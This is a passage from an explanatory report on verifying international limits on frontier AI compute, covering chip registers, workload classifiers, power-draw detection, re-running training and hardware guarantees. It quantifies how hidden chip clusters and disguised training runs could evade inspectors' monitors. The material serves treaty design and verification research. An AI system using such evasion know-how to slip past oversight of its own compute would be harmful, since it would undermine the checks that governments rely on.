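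Scher and his colleagues also propose a way for governments to lower the thresholds. In urgent cases, the head of the agreement's technical body could change the FLOP limits or the permitted cluster size immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council, initially the United States and China, approved it by consensus. Scher and his colleagues suggest the cluster limit might have to fall to eight H100s.

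The limit can't keep falling for long if methods keep improving. If they improve threefold a year, the limit would have to drop from 16 H100s to fewer than two to hold capability constant for two years. If they improve sixfold a year, it would have to drop to less than half of one chip. Governments would soon be monitoring gaming computers, which Scher and his colleagues consider certainly undesirable and perhaps impossible. They add that progress can come in jumps with little warning. By one estimate, the Transformer alone equaled about two years of ordinary progress.

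They therefore propose to restrict four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop
- distributed training that would let developers work outside monitored sites or get around the thresholds
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

The limits on chip research would also slow hardware upgrades. Officials would classify each restricted topic as either controlled or banned. Governments would monitor controlled research, and nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate models, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general ability.

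The FLOP limits in this scheme don't count longer answers or scaffolding, because these use no training computation. The draft's definition of methods for creating frontier models also excludes anything that doesn't change the weights, such as prompting, although the commentary on the research ban includes improvements in how models run. Scher and his colleagues acknowledge that a shift towards computation at inference could weaken the agreement, and argue for adopting it soon.

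### Can governments limit research?

Defining the forbidden research is difficult because nobody knows in advance what an idea will be good for. The Transformer began as an improvement to machine translation, so under the draft, officials in 2017 could reasonably have classified it as work on a particular application. A broader definition would cover more of this research, but also more harmless science. The broader version of the treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* restricts any improvement in the efficiency of AI development or use, any training method for consumer hardware, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.

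Research is even harder to observe. Inspectors can find a data centre by its electricity use, but developing a new algorithm may take only a few people and ordinary computers. Scher and his colleagues would rely on interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, auditors inside high-risk organisations, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers. They argue that this is manageable because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be essential. But they also estimate that the largest AI conferences attract about 70,000 people, and that millions more have basic training. They concede that foreign intelligence services could miss a small project.

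Such checks would also affect people who had done nothing wrong. Researchers could face interviews by foreign officials and have their employment monitored for years, and some would no longer be able to work in their field. For those left unemployed, the draft proposes payments, among other measures, like those an international centre made to former Soviet weapons scientists from 1994. The draft describes restrictions on research as "normally a bad idea" and accepts that governments could abuse the power to track researchers. It defends the proposal on the grounds that superintelligence could kill everyone, so readers who think that much less likely will probably conclude that the proposal would do too much harm.

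In the United States, the ban on teaching and publishing would face a constitutional challenge. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such secrecy violated free speech. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the source code of an encryption program was protected speech. It withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. AI research would be harder to keep secret than nuclear weapons or encryption, because most of the relevant knowledge is already public.

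The restrictions also depend on the researchers being human. If permitted models could do much of the work themselves, officials might interview every specialist in a country and still miss a project. Scher and his colleagues write that governments would then have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would require much more intrusive inspections.

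## How compliance could be verified

Inspectors would struggle to check what researchers are working on, but they can count and examine hardware. A government that says it is obeying a technology-based limit is really making five claims:

1. It has declared all its relevant chips.
2. Those chips have the permitted design and connections.
3. Nobody has altered them since.
4. They are doing the work that their owner declared.
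5. No model weights have left the site.

Each claim needs its own methods, and some of those methods are still only proposals. The claims also depend on each other. Even perfect monitoring of the declared chips does little good if the government has more hidden in a warehouse.

### Counting chips from the factory onwards

The register of chips described earlier would begin at the factory. Ansari gives a figure of fewer than two dozen plants worldwide for chips below the 14-nanometre class in 2023. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, add that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. The register would follow each chip through its life:

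1. The factory gives the chip a unique identity. This could come from tiny variations in its silicon that nobody can copy onto another chip, though Ansari says this technique needs more research.
2. The packaging plant, which joins the chip to its memory, reports how many chips it received, finished and scrapped.
3. The buyer reports where it installed the chip.
4. Inspectors visit the site and check the chip's identity.
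5. The owner hands in the chip for destruction when it fails.

At each stage, the chips received must equal those passed on, scrapped or still in stock. Nuclear inspectors keep similar accounts of uranium and plutonium, but they often have to weigh or sample material in bulk, which leaves some measurement error. Chips are separate items, so a count can in principle be exact. Ansari expects such a register to be possible in the near term.

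Verification is weakest for chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data on 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but it had matched only 15 per cent of the total to particular buildings, partly because it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. Even if a government declared all its chips, inspectors would find it hard to confirm that the list was complete.

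### How many missing chips matter

The count has to be accurate enough to reveal a violation, so it matters how few chips a violation takes. An H100 can perform about 10^15 16-bit operations per second. If it averages 40 per cent of that speed during training, then in a year, or 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, it performs

0.4 × 10^15 × 3.16 × 10^7 ≈ 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP

About 790 hidden H100s could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in a year, and about 79 could complete a run of 10^24. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests 10^25 as an initial ceiling, while the MIRI draft agreement bans training above 10^24. With 10,000 chips, the 10^25 run would take 29 days, so it could easily finish before the next inspection if inspections took place every three months.

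The table shows what a hidden site would look like at different ceilings. It uses Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about one kilowatt per chip and their descriptions of the cooling equipment.

| Ceiling (FLOP) | H100s needed for a one-year run | Power | Visible signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 79 | 0.08 MW | fits in a 12-metre container |
| 10^25 | 790 | 0.8 MW | chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
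| 10^26 | 7,900 | 8 MW | near the limit of satellite detection |
| 10^27 | 79,000 | 79 MW | large cooling plant, hard to conceal |

Satellites can identify data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. They acknowledge that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They think a state trying to hide a site might conceal anything from 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They conclude that the search for hidden sites will be the first part of verification to fail as ceilings drop.

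Inspectors rely on tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared nuclear sites, according to Baker, and then investigate the suspected locations. An AI agreement would need to give inspectors a similar right to visit suspicious buildings. They would have less evidence to guide them, because chips, unlike radioactive nuclear material, emit nothing that a detector at a border could pick up.

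A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP could therefore rely partly on finding buildings, but a ceiling of 10^24 or 10^25 has to rely on accounting for chips. Out of 20.2 million chips, 790 is about one in 25,000. Better training methods would make the count harder still. If they cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year, the number of hidden chips that matters after t years is

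790 ÷ g^t

for a model that would have taken 10^25 FLOP at the start.

| Gain per year | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 790 | 264 | 88 |
| 6 times | 790 | 132 | 22 |
| 16 times | 790 | 50 | 3 |

Even at the lowest rate, inspectors who could at first tolerate losing one chip in 25,000 could tolerate losing only one in 230,000 two years later. Faster chips have the same effect. A Blackwell chip is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so 320 of them could replace the original 790.

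At a declared site, inspectors also have to make sure that each chip is the registered one and not a dummy in the same casing. They can do this by sampling. If a fraction f of the chips is missing, then k random checks will find at least one gap with probability

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 790 chips had been removed from a site with 100,000, inspectors would need about 380 checks to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing. If only 79 were missing, they would need about 3,800. Cameras and seals on the doors would have to show that nobody removed anything between visits. None of this needs new technology, and Baker's rough calculations put the direct cost of inspections at or below what states accepted for nuclear non-proliferation, provided the rules cover only large-scale AI work in data centres.

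### Checking the design and looking for tampering

A laboratory can measure a chip's speed and memory bandwidth, as American rules already require for chips going to China. These tests would probably miss a hidden circuit that removes a limit when it receives a secret signal. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests publishing the design of a chip's security processor so that experts can analyse it and compare it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. Inspectors can check the connections between chips by looking at switches and cables, as in the pod scheme described earlier.

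Inspectors would also need to confirm that nobody has modified the chips. One way is to use a tamper-evident enclosure, a case that nobody can open without leaving a mark. Inspectors would photograph a seal with a random pattern when the owner installs the chip, then compare the seal with the photograph on later visits. A more elaborate enclosure uses sensors to detect an intrusion and then erases the chip's private keys, so the chip can no longer sign statements about itself.

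Ansari argues that governments should aim for this kind of evidence rather than tamper-proof chips. He distinguishes three kinds of attacker. Companies trying to avoid rules would mostly attack software, and existing protections such as signed firmware can stop many of these attacks. Well-funded groups could also physically attack selected chips with commercially available equipment. States have laboratories that can rewire a circuit or read secrets stored in it, and no protection is certain to withstand them. But these laboratories work on one chip at a time, and Ansari considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands of chips. If tampering leaves traces, inspectors have a chance to find them, which is roughly the standard that nuclear inspectors work to.

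This argument is convincing if breaking the ceiling takes thousands of chips, but less convincing if the ceiling is low. A state laboratory might well be able to alter 79 chips. At a site with 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to examine about 3,800 enclosures to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one of the altered chips. Ansari is more worried about states inserting a flaw during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip in a production run and leave every seal intact.

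### Telling training from other work

Training follows the regular cycle described earlier, while requests from users arrive irregularly. A workload classifier is a program that learns to distinguish training from answering requests by using signs such as power, temperature and memory use, without seeing the model or its data. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, but the records came from a computing centre where nobody was trying to hide anything. In April 2026 he wrote that nobody had systematically tested the classifiers against deliberate disguise.

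Several researchers published such tests later that year. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine readings that Nvidia's standard software already takes from each chip, across more than 1,400 runs on nine types of GPU. Over five rounds, they invented new ways to disguise training, then retrained their classifier to recognise them.

The classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time overall. Its accuracy averaged 92.2 per cent on types of disguise absent from its training data, but ranged from 43 to 87 per cent on the hardest ones, so it missed the best-disguised training more than half the time. It also wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of other work as training. At a site where 100,000 chips were running models and not training them, that could mean 3,000 false alarms at any moment, although inspectors could watch for longer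 before acting.

The readings also come from chips that the operator controls. Rahman and Tajdari assume that special hardware, which doesn't exist yet, prevents the operator from changing the readings. A sensor outside the chip avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of a single H200 ten million times a second. They could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were not in the classifier's training data. They also recorded 680 examples of training disguised as inference.

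Putting such a probe on every chip would be expensive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, therefore simulated a single meter for a whole data centre. They describe Gargiulo and Kulp's method as robust against many disguises but not all. Their own method relies on the rise and fall in power that occurs about once a second as chips alternate between calculating and communicating. This rhythm drifts, so they adapted a technique that sonar operators use to follow a tone that changes pitch.

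In the simulation, this method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The meter needed only two readings per second. One of eight disguises was effective against the method. Its strongest form hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but the method still detected at least 87 per cent of those runs over a full day. In small training experiments, this disguise required 93 to 267 per cent more computation to get the same result.

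The results are promising for catching a large run, but Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, and other computing work with a similar rhythm can also trigger the method. The training run in their simulation used 90 per cent of the site's AI power. A hidden run on 79 chips at a site with 100,000 would use less than 0.1 per cent. The simulated background contained several small training runs that the method was supposed to ignore.

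Measuring total energy doesn't reveal how much computation took place, because the energy per operation depends on the precision of the numbers, their values and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator can choose. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements on A100s and calculates how much hidden work a perfect power record might fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the machine's full capacity at the declared precision, because the hidden work might use faster, less precise arithmetic. One schedule examined in the paper did hide work equal to at least 0.41 times the machine's capacity.

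With all the extra restrictions in place, including a re-run of the declared work under known conditions, the upper bound on the fraction of computation an operator could hide fell to 0.059. That is a large improvement, but the same fraction of the computation on 100,000 H100s would still be about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP a year, enough for nearly nineteen runs of 10^25 FLOP. Because the figure is an upper bound, an operator might not be able to hide that much in practice.

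Inspectors can also compare the measurements with what the operator declared, which narrows the question to whether the two match. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings from an H200, some of which contain training hidden within declared inference.

### Re-running a sample of the work

Inspectors could also ask for records and repeat some of the work themselves. Yonadav Shavit proposed a system of this kind in 2023. It relies on a hash, a short code calculated from a file, which changes completely if anyone alters the file. In outline:

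1. The operator regularly saves the model's weights during training and notes which data it used.
2. It immediately gives inspectors a hash of each record, so it can't rewrite the record later.
3. Inspectors choose some records at random.
4. The operator sends those records to a data centre that both sides trust, where staff or software check them against the hashes.
5. The data centre repeats the training from one saved set of weights and checks that it arrives at the next.
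6. Inspectors add up the verified work and compare it with the total time that the registered chips had available.

The last step is necessary because an operator could do everything it declared and also train an undeclared model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this step compute accounting. If too few chip-hours remain unexplained, the operator could not have completed a prohibited training run.

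Inspectors may need to check only a small number of records. A 10^24 FLOP training run at a site with 100,000 H100s would use about 0.079 per cent of the chips' time in a year. By the formula given earlier, a random sample of about 3,800 records would give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of selecting at least one false record. If each record covered one chip-hour, eight chips could re-run the whole sample in about 20 days. Re-running a segment of a large training run would take many more chips at once, because the model wouldn't fit on eight.

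This calculation assumes that a false record always fails the check. In practice, even an honest re-run rarely gives exactly the same results, because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. *OVIG* (2026) explains that exact repetition is hard to achieve in training systems built for speed. It proposes comparing the corrections to the weights and accepting differences as large as those that honest re-runs produce. This tolerance may also let some false records pass.

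*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) shows how to check a computation in smaller parts. The operator stores intermediate results between blocks of a model's layers, so a customer can choose particular layers and training steps for a re-run. The system is meant for companies that pay someone else to fine-tune or run a model, so rival governments would need stronger guarantees.

Finding a place to do the re-runs may be the hardest part. The operator has to believe that nobody there can steal its model, and the inspectors have to believe that the operator can't fake the result. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order".

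### Statements from the hardware itself

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor that runs code without letting the rest of the machine read or change it. It can also support attestation. Before any confidential work starts, the chip uses its private key to sign a description of its configuration and software, and an outside party checks that the description matches what it expected. Treaty inspectors could use attestation to confirm that the chips were running approved code without seeing the weights or data.

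TEEs on GPUs are improving quickly. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that they did not yet work across several chips. Nvidia now describes a protected mode that covers up to eight linked Blackwell GPUs, and VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72 extends it to all 72 GPUs in a rack. A frontier training run would still involve many racks, so inspectors would have to combine the statements from every rack and check that none was missing.

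Physical attacks are a bigger obstacle. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) notes that the makers of commercial AI chips do not design against them. That is reasonable when the customer rents chips from a cloud company and worries mainly about hackers, but under a treaty, the party being checked owns the building where the chips are kept and has physical access to them.

On-chip metering would count the operations a chip performs, so that inspectors could compare the total with a FLOP limit. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and traffic on its links. Adapting them would be the cheapest option, but they were designed for finding faults, and firmware can access them. Ansari considers this the weakest approach against a dishonest owner. The licence locks described earlier would also keep a count.

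The most ambitious proposal is a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG). *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British government research agency ARIA, develops the idea. A separate "guarantee processor" would sit beside the AI chip inside a secure enclosure. All instructions and data would pass through it, so it could count operations, record hashes of training data, encrypt what left the chip and block connections to unauthorised chips. Because it would account for all the chip's activity, it could also help prove that the chip had not done something, such as take part in a large training run.

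The same device could enforce new rules after a software update, which is why its designers call it flexible. It would need a reliable clock, a secure source of random numbers and enough speed to keep up with the AI chip. Nobody has published figures for how much it would slow the chip down. If an attacker defeated this one processor, all its guarantees would fail.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG is feasible, but say early versions may have to compromise on security and strong physical protection could take several years. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. According to Ansari, nobody had manufactured the design or tested it against physical attack as of April 2026.

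### Whether the weights have left

Limits on outgoing data can slow a theft, but they can't show that the data that left was harmless. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre in a form that inspectors can check later. A device on every external cable would hash all the traffic. The inspectors would receive only the hashes, while the operator would store the original data.

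Inspectors could later pick hashes at random and require the operator to produce the matching data. A secure facility would re-run the model on the recorded questions and check that it gave the recorded answers. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of revealing an operator who misreported one record in a thousand. The device would also rewrite the technical parts of each message, such as its exact timing, because someone could hide information in them.

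Neither side would have to trust a processor supplied by the other. This matters because, according to a survey that Cankaya and colleagues cite, no single technique can give enough assurance that a chip is free of hidden flaws when a very capable state might have inserted them. Simple optical splitters would let the operator see everything the device sent to the inspectors and confirm that it was only hashes.

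For now this is only a design, though Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. As with re-running training, a model may not give exactly the same answer twice, and an operator might hide some information in the permitted differences. The operator would also have to store all of its traffic for as long as the agreement required.

Guards and physical searches would still be necessary, as they are with limits on outgoing data. Even a complete record would start on the day the inspectors installed the device, so it would not show whether someone had copied the weights before then.

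### What a treaty needs and what is ready

Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. He rated each as usable now, achievable in the near term, in need of research and development, or speculative. The mechanisms that are usable now suit a government regulating its own companies, because it can demand cloud providers' billing records and check customers' identities, but a treaty between rivals can't depend on records that the other side's companies keep.

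He places six mechanisms at the core of a multilateral treaty. Governments could already use physical inspections and some controls on chip factories and their equipment. The other four still need research and development: on-chip metering, records that prove how a developer trained a model, FlexHEG and hardware off-switches. He based these ratings on his own reading of published work, and notes that companies or intelligence agencies may secretly be further ahead. The 2026 tests have since improved the outlook for workload classification and TEEs, but not for mechanisms that require new chips.

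He expects those to take six to eight years or more to come into wide use. He also thinks governments can require them only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, which might last until about 2032 in a pessimistic case or 2036 in an optimistic one. The delay also affects the breakout calculation, because if training methods improve threefold each year, then after six years one hidden H100 could do in a year what 790 could do at the start. Progress might be slower under a worldwide ceiling, but a system designed to detect 790 missing chips could be out of date before it was finished.

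### Which kind of limit is easiest to verify

A mobility limit is the easiest to verify at declared sites. Inspectors only have to identify the chips and confirm that they are still there, and don't need to know what the chips are computing. They can make these checks today with visits, cameras and seals. Location attestation could reduce the number of visits.

Inspectors can verify limits on chip architecture by testing samples at the factory, because a chip's design is fixed once it leaves. Connections between chips need continuous monitoring, because an owner can change them quickly.

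Limits on upgrades are the hardest to verify, because new firmware and new models leave no physical trace. To confirm that nobody has loaded a better model, inspectors would have to know what the chips are running, which requires re-runs of the computation, trusted execution environments (TEEs) or flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). A chip with its model built into the silicon is an exception, because inspectors who identify the chip also identify the model, though not any adapter stored in its memory.

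## What verification would reveal, and whether rivals would accept it

A government that could reliably prove it is obeying a hardware limit may still refuse to do so, because inspectors who come to check its chips may learn other things useful to their own government. Whether rivals would accept a limit therefore depends partly on how much the inspectors need to see.

### The dead zone for arms control

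Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two American scholars of arms control, think inspectors would need to see too much. They make the case in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection by Sarah Kreps, Miles Brundage and others. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Civilian and military AI look alike. The same algorithms can organise a supply chain or coordinate a swarm of armed drones, and an army can convert a civilian system quickly because most of the change is in software.
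2. AI is deeply integrated into both the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors can't confine themselves to a few specialised sites.
3. To verify a limit, they would need extensive access to internal systems and code.
4. That access would expose algorithms, training data and patterns of use, which a rival could exploit in war or in business.
5. States will therefore refuse, even when a limit would benefit both sides.

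Vaynman and Volpe call this situation the "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology also has civilian and military uses, but it occupies a narrow niche. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns very little about the country's tanks or aircraft, so states could accept visits from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Vaynman and Volpe consider proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed because AI is not confined to a niche. They think this barrier would remain even if relations between the rivals improved.

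Biotechnology is closer to AI in this respect. *Proving the Negative*, an article for the defence website War on the Rocks (Daley, 2026), gives the example of a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons in a factory full of unrelated trade secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no permanent inspection system. Daley adds that ordinary political disputes, including one over export controls, also helped prevent one.

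The argument is strongest for rules about what a model can do or what an army may use it for. Vaynman and Volpe write mainly about inspecting AI models, and it is hard to see how anyone could check a model's abilities without some access to it. They don't show that a rule about cables or chip types would require the same access.

### Making military AI recognisable

Vaynman and Volpe would try to keep military systems distinguishable from civilian ones rather than limit AI itself. They point out that long-range missiles and space rockets stood on similar launch sites in the 1960s. By the 1970s the superpowers had put their missiles in hardened underground silos, while space agencies kept launching from above ground. This made the two much easier to tell apart, though nobody did it to help inspectors.

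Governments could create a similar difference on purpose. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that military AI could run on dedicated chips or distinctive hardware, use networks isolated from civilian ones, or carry a cryptographic watermark. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would set these standards and require other countries to adopt them in exchange for military AI technology.

They expect companies to join for commercial reasons. American chemical companies took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

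A rule that military AI must use dedicated chips would be a technology-based limit, but it wouldn't cap frontier AI, because a country could obey it and still train more capable civilian models. The rule would also be hard to verify. An inspector who found a military chip would know its purpose, but ordinary chips could also be used for military work. To rule out that use, the inspector would have to see what the ordinary chips were running, and Vaynman and Volpe expect states to refuse that access.

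They leave the detailed rules to a later study and say the scheme depends on several assumptions. One is that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most economically valuable work) would not gain an overwhelming advantage. They concede that if it would, the temptation to cheat might be too strong for any agreement to hold. Another assumption is that the rules would not expose companies' strategic secrets.

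### What hardware inspections would expose

Part of the dead-zone argument doesn't apply to a limit on hardware. The limit can cover both civilian and military chips, as the INF Treaty covered both nuclear and conventional missiles, so inspectors don't have to tell the two kinds of chip apart. Inspectors can also check switches and cables without seeing any code.

But a worldwide limit would have to cover military and intelligence data centres, which would otherwise be obvious places to hide a training run. Inspectors there could learn a lot from the hardware alone. Daley's examples include how quickly a state could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites support national security. The table matches these and a few other examples to each kind of limit.

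| Limit | What inspectors need to see | What else they might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | samples from the factory | production volumes, faults, details of new designs |
| Connections | switches, cables and data rates | how the operator organises its machines, and their bottlenecks |
| Location | the number and identity of chips at each site | total computing power, and which buildings to attack in a war |
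| Upgrades | firmware and evidence of what the chips run | the timing of experiments, and perhaps training methods |

A register of facilities, used to verify location limits, would give a rival a list of targets. The RAND collection includes a chapter by Karl Mueller on deterring attacks on AI projects. Concealing a facility is one way to protect it, and a register would remove that protection. This matters more for small or secret data centres than for the largest ones, which satellites can already find.

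How much inspectors need to see also depends on how low the ceiling is. If 79 hidden chips are enough for a violation, inspectors may ask to enter almost any building with a suitable power supply, including military bases. A low ceiling therefore involves much of the intrusion that a hardware limit was supposed to avoid.

Controls at chip factories would reduce the need for such visits. Advanced chip production is concentrated, which suggests that AI has choke points, at least for the next few years. Vaynman and Volpe think AI lacks the choke points of technologies that need specialised factories, which is partly why they doubt that any single power could control it. Their example of DeepSeek shows that a country can build good models despite export controls, but DeepSeek still used Nvidia's chips.

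The dead-zone argument seems weak against limits on chip design and connections, stronger against location limits that cover secret sites, and strongest against limits on upgrades, where inspectors have to know what the chips are running.

### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar trade-off in early 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes need to visit the site. Those visits would also give them a chance to spy. According to Daley, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

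Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept, and neither came from seismology. The negotiators also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and they never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only category that needed intrusive inspections.

Scientists could say how large an explosion had to be for their instruments to detect it, but not how much risk of cheating was acceptable. Opponents of a complete ban pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but nobody knew how practical it would be to dig such a cavity in secret. Opponents assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of being caught.

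Negotiators on AI would have the same kind of argument. They would have to decide how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to detect, with what probability and how soon. A politician who disliked the agreement could cite any imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody could verify compliance.

The 1963 deadlock eventually ended. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union at first allowed each other up to 20 short-notice inspections a year. The Soviet leadership had changed its mind about inspections, even though missile bases were no less secret than before. This is some evidence that a refusal to disclose need not be permanent, although data centres are much more entangled with the civilian economy than missile bases are.

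### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley argues that new monitoring technology can ease the trade-off, because satellites and remote sensors can replace some visits, but that the same improvements also help inspectors learn things they were not supposed to know. A series of signed statements about chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. The same statements, combined with satellite images, power use, job advertisements and scientific papers, might reveal when the next model is due. A rival could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI.

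Daley thinks this could produce a feedback loop:

1. A government worries about what a rival could infer, so it restricts the data it provides.
2. With less data, the rival is less sure that the government is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. The higher standard requires more access, which makes the first government more worried about spying.

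Better AI speeds this up because it improves both data analysis and methods of cheating. A stronger monitoring system could therefore make agreement less likely. Daley has no AI agreement to test this on, and satellites helped the Cold War missile treaties more than they hurt them. But records from a large data centre might reveal much more about the rest of the economy than a satellite photograph of a silo does.

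His main remedy is what he calls filterability. Inspectors' equipment should separate the answer they need from everything else, and the inspected government should be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks of unneeded information in six limited verification tasks. He calls it "conjecture" whether this could work across a whole treaty against a determined state. Filterability also would not restrict what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

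Daley also recommends that the two sides test monitoring methods together before their negotiating positions harden. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades doing this for nuclear test monitoring, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later used its ideas. Daley thinks AI is developing too quickly for such a long process and suggests short rounds of testing, perhaps unofficial at first.

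### Warning as an easier bargain than a cap

Under the agreement Daley has in mind, the United States and China would announce in advance any training run above a certain amount of computation and let a joint body monitor it. An unannounced run above that amount would break the agreement. Both countries could continue developing AI with no limit on capability, but neither would be surprised by the other.

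Daley considers this deal weaker but more achievable than a cap, because neither side has to give up a model it wants to build. It would suit two rivals who both expected any lead to be short. A rival that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to agree, because a warning would give the other side time to respond. Daley assumes that both sides want such a deal and does not try to prove it.

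A warning agreement is easier mainly because the parties give up less. They would still have to reveal much of the same information, because inspectors would need to count chips, check declarations and investigate suspicious sites. Inspectors would also have to find a secret run before the owner could copy the finished model.

### Checking compliance without seeing secrets

Some researchers think cryptography could remove much of the conflict between assurance and secrecy. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes methods that let one country run an agreed program on its private data and share the result with another. The second country can confirm that the right program and data were used, but never sees the data.

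This would weaken Vaynman and Volpe's claim that verification must expose code, but it would not show that a country had declared all its chips. Governments would still have to agree on how much doubt to accept, which they failed to do in 1963.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* is more optimistic than Vaynman and Volpe. It makes deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions but still concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology. It suggests that, with a serious effort, states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years. Some agreements could use existing hardware, while others would need large investments in new equipment.

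Chinese and Western researchers have also begun to study the problem together. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by twelve of them (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They draw on past cooperation between the two countries and discuss how to turn broad goals for AI into specific claims that someone can check. They group verification methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, which they regard as complementary. Most of the methods described earlier seem to fit these headings. Visits and interviews are oversight, cryptographic records of a training run are proof, and monitoring devices on chips or cables are infrastructure.

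Shih and colleagues are cautious about how soon governments could use these mechanisms, which they write "vary in maturity." They say that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing, and discussion with officials and companies. They also consider how the two countries could develop verification technology that both would trust. The paper is evidence that experts on both sides can work together on the subject, but it doesn't commit either government to anything.

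### Disclosure as a way to avoid war

A country might also accept inspections for its own protection. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, imagine that the United States is about to develop AI powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival. A rival that feared this might attack first. The United States could lower that risk by showing that it would not, or could not, use its AI to threaten them. Daley expects the least cooperation when one country has a large lead, but the risk of attack gives even that country a reason to reveal something.

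One measure they consider is hardware that prevents AI systems from having the most threatening capabilities, such as designing new weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Their example is FlexHEG, the guarantee processor described earlier. They see problems with relying on it, including the time it would take to develop.

The rival would have to believe that the American systems it knew about lacked these abilities and that no other systems existed. To rule out a secret system, it might need to track large amounts of computing power inside the United States. A model without any obviously dangerous ability could still speed up scientific research in general, which might lead to new weapons. Blocking all such research would remove much of what makes AI useful.

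Patell and Guest therefore doubt that hardware alone could reassure a rival that was certain the United States would dominate it. A rival would need less convincing if it doubted that AI could give anyone such an advantage, or expected to catch up. Hardware limits, combined with diplomacy and rules on how the government uses AI, might then be enough to prevent an attack, even if the evidence was incomplete. This argument is theoretical, and no government has tried the strategy with AI.

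### Diplomacy in late 2026

American and Chinese officials have started to discuss AI risks, but not limits on hardware. The talks came out of a summit in Beijing in May 2026. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted before they began that China had announced them as a formal result of the summit, while the United States had issued no matching statement.

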